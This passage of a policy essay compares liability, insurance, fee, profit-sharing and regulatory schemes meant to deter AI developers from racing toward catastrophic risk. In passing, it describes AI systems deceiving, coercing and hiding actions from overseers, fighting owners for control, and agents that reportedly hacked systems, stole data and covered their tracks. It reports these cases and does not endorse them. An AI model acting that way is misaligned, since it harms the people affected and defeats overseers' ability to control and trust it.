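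The timing of a charge or penalty affects deterrence, as does its size. Developers pay fees, deposits and insurance premiums while they are still solvent and subject to the courts. Damages and prison sentences come after an accident, when the company may be bankrupt or, if it has won the race, too powerful for the courts to punish.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's answer to uncollected judgments is to charge a developer for having risked a catastrophe when one of its systems causes a smaller, related accident. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets each plaintiff's punitive award at

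S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from outcomes in which nobody could collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the company should have expected from the system. The first fraction therefore divides N among victims in proportion to their injuries.

The second fraction measures how closely an injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity EP is 1. If the same precautions cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

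Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces patients into taking part and doesn't tell its human overseers. Some patients fall ill and sue. Suppose releasing the system also carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the expected harm from that risk is $80 billion. If the company should have expected $100 million in compensable injuries, a patient with $2 million in injuries accounts for 2% of that total. The patient receives 2% of the $80 billion, or $1.6 billion, in punitive damages if precautions against the injury would have reduced the extinction risk by an average amount. If they would have reduced it half as much, the award is $800 million.

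Juries already estimate a plaintiff's losses, but N is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the system is capable of each and how likely it would be to attempt it. The total is a lower bound because it omits ways nobody thought of. Evaluators should also ignore the fact that an accident has happened and estimate the risk a reasonable person with the company's information would have seen when the company trained or released the system.

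One of Weil's shortcuts would weaken the formula. He says a jury could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, but this works only if some such harm was certain to happen. Suppose the company had a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in injuries and a 90% chance of causing none. Expected injuries are $100 million, so if the injuries occur, the victims should together receive ten times N, or $800 billion, which makes the company's expected payment $80 billion. If the jury uses the actual $1 billion, the victims receive $80 billion and the expected payment falls to $8 billion.

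The correct calculation can produce an award larger than a company can pay. To make a developer expect to pay $80 billion, the total award must be $160 billion if the chance of a near miss is 50%, but if the chance is 1%, it must be $8 trillion, twice what Alphabet was worth in January 2026. Weil responds to the worry that near misses may be rare by saying that developers need only expect one. But if they think one is unlikely, few of them could pay the award required.

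The formula partly addresses the worry that companies will prevent only the small accidents. If a company prevents nine-tenths of them without reducing the catastrophic risk, CT falls by nine-tenths, each remaining victim's share of N grows tenfold, and the expected punitive damages stay the same. Weil notes that a company could still avoid these damages by eliminating compensable accidents altogether. Limited assets also let a company lower its expected payment by preventing only some accidents. Suppose a company has $380 billion and an even chance of a near miss that would lead to a $160 billion award, so it expects to pay $80 billion. If it cuts that chance to 5%, the award rises to $1.6 trillion, but the company can pay only $380 billion. Its expected payment falls to $19 billion, so it saves $61 billion by suppressing warnings.

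Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that the awards might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and that courts' estimates would be improvised and vary widely. The paper argues that the signal to developers would be so indirect that they might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil accepts that this would be a large change, since punitive damages now require malice or recklessness and courts have never based them on risks that did not materialise. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make it.

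In principle, these damages could deter even a developer that expects to win everything, because N includes the value of everyone's life. If rushing raised the chance of extinction by one in 400,000, N would rise by $200 billion. That increase plus $20 billion in ordinary damages would exceed a gain of $215 billion. But if a near miss had a 50% chance of happening, the award would be $400 billion, more than investors thought Anthropic was worth in February 2026. The damages would also deter the developer only if it expected a verdict before its lead put it beyond the reach of the courts.

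### Money set aside before deployment

Tan proposes making developers put up the money in advance. In an escrow account, a third party holds the developer's money and returns it only if certain conditions are met. With a catastrophe bond, outside investors supply the money. They earn interest for bearing the risk and lose their principal if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

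Suppose the company in the running example has $200 billion, posts all of it as a deposit, and covers the other $300 billion with a catastrophe bond. Moving fast adds $8 billion to the expected loss on the company's deposit and $12 billion to the investors' expected loss. If the investors can see how fast the company is moving, they will demand that much more interest, and the company will be careful because it faces the full $20 billion. If they can't, they will charge the same interest either way, and the company will move fast because only the $8 billion deters it.

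A deposit also helps with uncollected judgments, because the developer has to recover its money instead of victims having to collect from the developer. If the courts collapse, the developer is left waiting for its money. The drawback is that, at 10% interest, tying up $500 billion costs $50 billion a year whether or not the developer is careful. That cost discourages developers from building dangerous systems at all, and it favours those that can raise money cheaply.

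If the prize is worth $2 trillion, a deposit that the developer loses only after an accident would have to be $5.375 trillion to deter the developer, and nobody could post that much. A deposit of anything above $215 billion is enough if the developer instead forfeits it for releasing a model without a safety certificate, but that rule is close to a licensing system.

### Compulsory insurance and foom liability

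A law could instead require developers to insure against the harm they might do. If an insurer covers the whole $500 billion and can tell how careful the company is, it charges about $5 billion if the company moves carefully and $25 billion if it moves fast. The company then moves carefully, no matter how little it owns.

Insurance also adds a second estimate of the risk, which matters because liability can fail to deter an overconfident developer. If a developer thinks haste adds one percentage point of risk but its insurer thinks it adds four, the developer has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate. Weil favours mandatory insurance partly for this reason, and would scale the required cover to a system's dangerous capabilities. A company could then train or release a system only if an insurer agreed to sell it a policy it could afford.

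But if the insurer can't observe how careful a company is, compulsory insurance makes matters worse. A company with $800 billion would have moved carefully to protect its own money. Once it is fully insured at a flat premium, it pays nothing extra for rushing. Insurers usually limit this problem by making customers pay part of each loss and by inspecting what they insure.

The amount of cover required is a greater difficulty for mandatory insurance. A company with $200 billion in assets needs more than $175 billion of extra cover before rushing becomes unprofitable. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks. A mandate that today's insurers could meet would therefore hardly affect a developer's decision to rush, while one large enough to matter might amount to a ban, because no insurer would sell the policy. Insurers, like developers, would also pay nothing after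 human extinction, so insurers have no reason to charge for that risk.

Companies might also avoid the insurance mandate. Legislators would have to define which AI research is risky enough to need coverage, and start-ups could design their systems to fall just outside the definition. Some countries might license insurers that sell cheap policies and could never pay a large claim.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a related rule, which he called "foom liability", in 2023. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it suddenly overtakes everyone. Hanson would make developers strictly liable for certain harms and increase the damages when an accident resembles the start of such a takeoff. The damages would be

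(B + H) × F^n,

where H is the harm, B is a fixed base amount, F is a multiplier above 1, and n is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, large changes in the AI's values, fighting its owner for control, and stealing from others.

Suppose B is $50 million and F is 3. An accident that causes $50 million in harm and shows four of the signs would cost the developer $8.1 billion. The base amount makes even a nearly harmless accident expensive. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on their own and tried to steal data and hide what they had done. If a court counted those as three signs, and someone proved a small loss, OpenAI would owe about $1.35 billion.

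Under Hanson's formula, a jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of extinction, as it does under Weil's, but the multiplier isn't tied to the actual risk. Two of the formula's conditions are acting as an agent and handling a wide range of tasks. Most useful AI agents already meet both, so with F at 3 their developers could owe nine times the harm for an accident that showed no sign of a takeoff. Large multipliers can also push damages above a developer's total assets, which is one reason to combine foom liability with compulsory insurance.

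A developer competing for a $2 trillion prize would willingly pay an extra $20 billion in premiums. Insurance could stop the developer from racing only if insurers refused to cover it or based their premiums on much more harm.

### Risk-priced fees

Trout proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disasters too large for private insurance, and the government would cover those losses. Because a developer would pay before training, it couldn't escape the fee through bankruptcy or the collapse of the courts.

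A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, while experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too.

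Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests that the agency ignore a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could then keep fees low only by colluding, and each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Trout would add heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of independent experts.

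The fee has to reward care. Trout criticises the fees that US nuclear plants paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. Yet Trout also recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If nothing else affected the fee, a company that skipped its safety tests would pay as much as one that ran them. The fee might lead companies to train smaller models, but it would give them no reason to train those models more carefully. The plan therefore needs fees set individually for each company, which Trout mentions but does not work out.

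Trout concedes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. This undermines the promise to compensate victims but not the deterrent, because the developer still has to pay the fee. Disagreement among experts about the risk is a greater problem. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction implies a fee of $80 billion, while a 1% chance implies $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The choice of experts could therefore decide whether the fee was affordable or amounted to a ban.

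The money would help pay for safety research through a scheme that adds more public money when more developers contribute to a project. Under its standard formula, four developers giving $1 million each would produce a fund of $16 million, while one developer giving $4 million would get no top-up. This shared research could make a developer safer without making it fall behind its competitors.

Among the rules that put a price on risk, a risk fee has the best chance of deterring a developer that expects to win everything. If rushing raises the chance of extinction by one in 400,000, an accurate fee rises by $200 billion, and the developer has to pay it whether or not a near miss occurs. The government would have to be willing to charge that much to companies that it also wants to see beat China.

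### Executives and the bills of autumn 2026

The threat of prison does not depend on a company's assets, and an executive can't spread that risk across a portfolio as an investor can. Senators took up the idea after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Republican Josh Hawley said that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that hacking laws could fall short because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Ohm thought ordinary tort law was flexible enough to cover many cases, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

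Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking law. The act would make operators civilly and criminally liable if they recklessly let their agents do damage by hacking, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

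Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

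A third text, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The failed Illinois shield would have removed liability for accidents defined by similar thresholds.

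| Proposal | When a developer would be liable | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking | Senate bill |
| CLAIM Act | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Its model caused a catastrophe, even if it took reasonable care | Model text for legislators |

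Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, but Roll Call described it the same day as upcoming. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Most of the other Republicans at Hawley's hearing stressed competition with China. Bessent and Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. But Weil told Bloomberg that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc).

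The Senate bill's test of reasonable safeguards resembles negligence, so a court would probably ask how well a company contained its agent rather than whether it should have been building a more capable one. The other two texts use strict liability, which would make a developer also consider how fast it develops AI. But the model bill applies strict liability only to the largest accidents, where companies are least able to pay, and leaves near misses to existing law. It does make some additional assets available for damages by making every frontier developer in a model's chain of development liable for the full amount. Developers that release a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

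Personal penalties would deter some people in a company far more than others. Suppose rushing adds four percentage points to the chance of an accident, and prosecutors win a conviction after one accident in four. Rushing then adds one percentage point to a responsible person's chance of prison. A founder who owns a tenth of the company and expects to gain $21.5 billion from rushing would have to value staying free at more than $2 trillion to be deterred on financial grounds alone. For a safety manager who expects a $20,000 bonus for an on-time launch, the threshold would be $2 million. Criminal liability would therefore work best if the law required such a manager to certify each release, as US law already requires executives to certify their company's accounts.

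Prosecutions might not follow. Many people contribute to a decision to release a model, but prosecutors would have to prove an individual's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Those responsible may have left by the time the harm comes to light, as happened at DuPont. A president can also pardon federal crimes, which might reassure executives whose company the government depends on. Even if prosecution were likely, a leader who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe may accept the risk of prison to prevent it.

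### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, its competitors would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. US insurers already do something similar through state guaranty associations when one of them becomes insolvent.

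The scheme is meant to make companies watch one another. Suppose the company in the running example has $200 billion and no large prize to win. It gains $7 billion by moving fast, but its haste adds $12 billion to its rivals' expected bill. They could offer it $10 billion to slow down, and both sides would be better off. Friedman expects companies to agree on audits and safety practices, to share tools for aligning AI, and perhaps to insure one another as large American law firms do. The statute could exempt these agreements from antitrust law.

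The obvious objection to making rivals pay is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. If rivals had to cover everything above $100 billion, a company with $800 billion would move fast, because haste would add only $4 billion to its own expected damages. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its assets. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety breakthrough, so he also considers making rivals pay sooner and treating their payments as loans. He adds that judgment-proof companies already pass the cost of their risks to the public, while his scheme would pass it to competitors, who are better placed to object.

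More seriously, Tan's model suggests that sharing liability can encourage racing. In the earlier example, making the leader liable for $100 billion raised the race threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, because a developer could avoid that liability by letting its rival go first. Suppose the damages are $200 billion and the follower must pay the half that the leader can't. Each company then owes $100 billion whoever leads, and the threshold falls back to 12.5. A company that expects to pay for its rival's disaster anyway has less reason to avoid causing one itself. Charging each company according to its riskiness would reduce this effect, but the scheme mainly depends on companies being able to monitor and restrain one another.

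If developers can make binding agreements, they could avoid racing even when the prize is large. Most of the $200 billion that one company expects to gain by improving its chance of winning comes at its rivals' expense. As a group, the companies gain only $15 billion from rushing and expect to pay $20 billion in damages, so they would agree to take care. A single developer outside the agreement, perhaps in another country, could undermine it.

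The industry's combined wealth is also limited. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, four times Alphabet's value in January 2026. And if a company expects to drive its rivals out of business, it cannot expect them to restrain it for long.

### Sharing the winner's profits

Windfall clauses directly reduce the prize for winning the race. A developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits it makes from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the idea in 2020, with profit thresholds set as a share of world output. The promise costs a company almost nothing unless it achieves something like general AI.

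A windfall clause slows a race more if the money goes to the losing developers than if it goes to the public, though giving it to the public may be fairer. The winner of the $2 trillion prize would have to give the public more than 97.5% of its windfall before ordinary damages deterred haste. If it shared the windfall with a single rival instead, just under half would be enough, because the payment would raise the value of losing as well as lower the value of winning.

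Enforcement is the main difficulty. Courts could enforce a market leader's promise like any other contract, but a company that expects to become more powerful than the state could sign without changing its plans. Even a winner without that much power might reinvest its earnings so that it reported little profit, or might seek influence instead of money. Companies can also abandon voluntary promises before those promises cost them anything, as OpenAI did with its cap on investors' returns.

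Developers could avoid some of these problems by exchanging shares now. If each owned a large part of the others, they would all profit no matter which one won, and nobody would have to collect a payment later. However, the exchange would be meant to weaken competition, and antitrust law restricts such arrangements for that reason.

Profit-sharing would also do little to restrain a leader who is racing to keep general AI out of the wrong hands. It might help if rivals signed too and the leader trusted them to share power as well as money, but few of the leaders' emails and public statements suggest that much trust.

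### Approval before deployment

All these rules let the developer decide whether to release a model and try to change what it gains or loses by doing so. A system of prior approval forbids release until a regulator has found the model safe enough. If the state can enforce the ban, it doesn't matter how much the developer values the prize, what it owns, or whether it underestimates the danger. Shavell argued in the 1980s that regulation has the advantage over liability when injurers can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape suit, and both conditions apply to the worst AI accidents.

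Shavell also argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and this applies to AI. Friedman points out that leading AI companies have more expertise and money than the officials who would oversee them, and that their technology may change before a rule takes effect. For example, a law that covers only models above a certain size could miss smaller models that have become just as dangerous.

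The regulator has to catch most careless work and make rejection costly. Suppose it detects haste 80% of the time, and full damages also apply, so that getting away with haste is worth $195 billion to the company. If a rejected company only has to go back and do the missing tests, it loses nothing by trying to skip them. To deter the attempt, the regulator has to make each rejection cost the company about $49 billion, through a fine or a long wait before it can reapply. A regulator that is too strict also does harm, by keeping useful systems from the public.

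Approval before release would also miss accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face incident. At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. 葉 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted the government to shift computing power away from automating AI research. Either measure would come closer to controlling the pace of the race than a check on finished products.

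Congress has considered several versions of federal oversight. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework in October with a federal role in testing. A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems.

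If the September draft overrode state tort law as well as state AI laws, developers would face regulation instead of liability. They would then lose their financial reason to do more than the regulator demanded, which matters most when the regulator knows less than they do. Keeping both liability and regulation would give a company that passed a weak test a reason to keep looking for dangers. Neither would bind companies in China, so a developer that feared losing to a Chinese rival would still press the government to approve its models quickly.

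| Proposal | Premise it addresses | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss punitive damages | 3 (uncollected judgments) | A near miss must come first, and the company must be able to pay |
| Escrow and catastrophe bonds | 2 (capped losses) and 3 | Nobody can post enough to cover the worst accidents |
| Compulsory insurance and foom liability | 2, and overconfidence under 5 (beliefs) | Insurers can't cover catastrophes and have no reason to price extinction |
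| Risk-priced fees | 2, 3 and overconfidence under 5 | Experts disagree widely, and fees must reward care |
| Criminal liability for executives | 2 | Guilt is hard to prove, and committed leaders may accept the risk |
| Strict liability bills | None directly; they cover harm despite reasonable care | Caps and uncollected judgments remain |
| Shared residual liability | 2, and rivalry under 4 (the prize) | Rivals must be able to restrain one another |
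| Windfall clauses | 4 | Nobody can enforce them on a winner stronger than the state |
| Prior approval | 2 to 5, by forbidding the act | It needs a capable regulator and may miss internal use |
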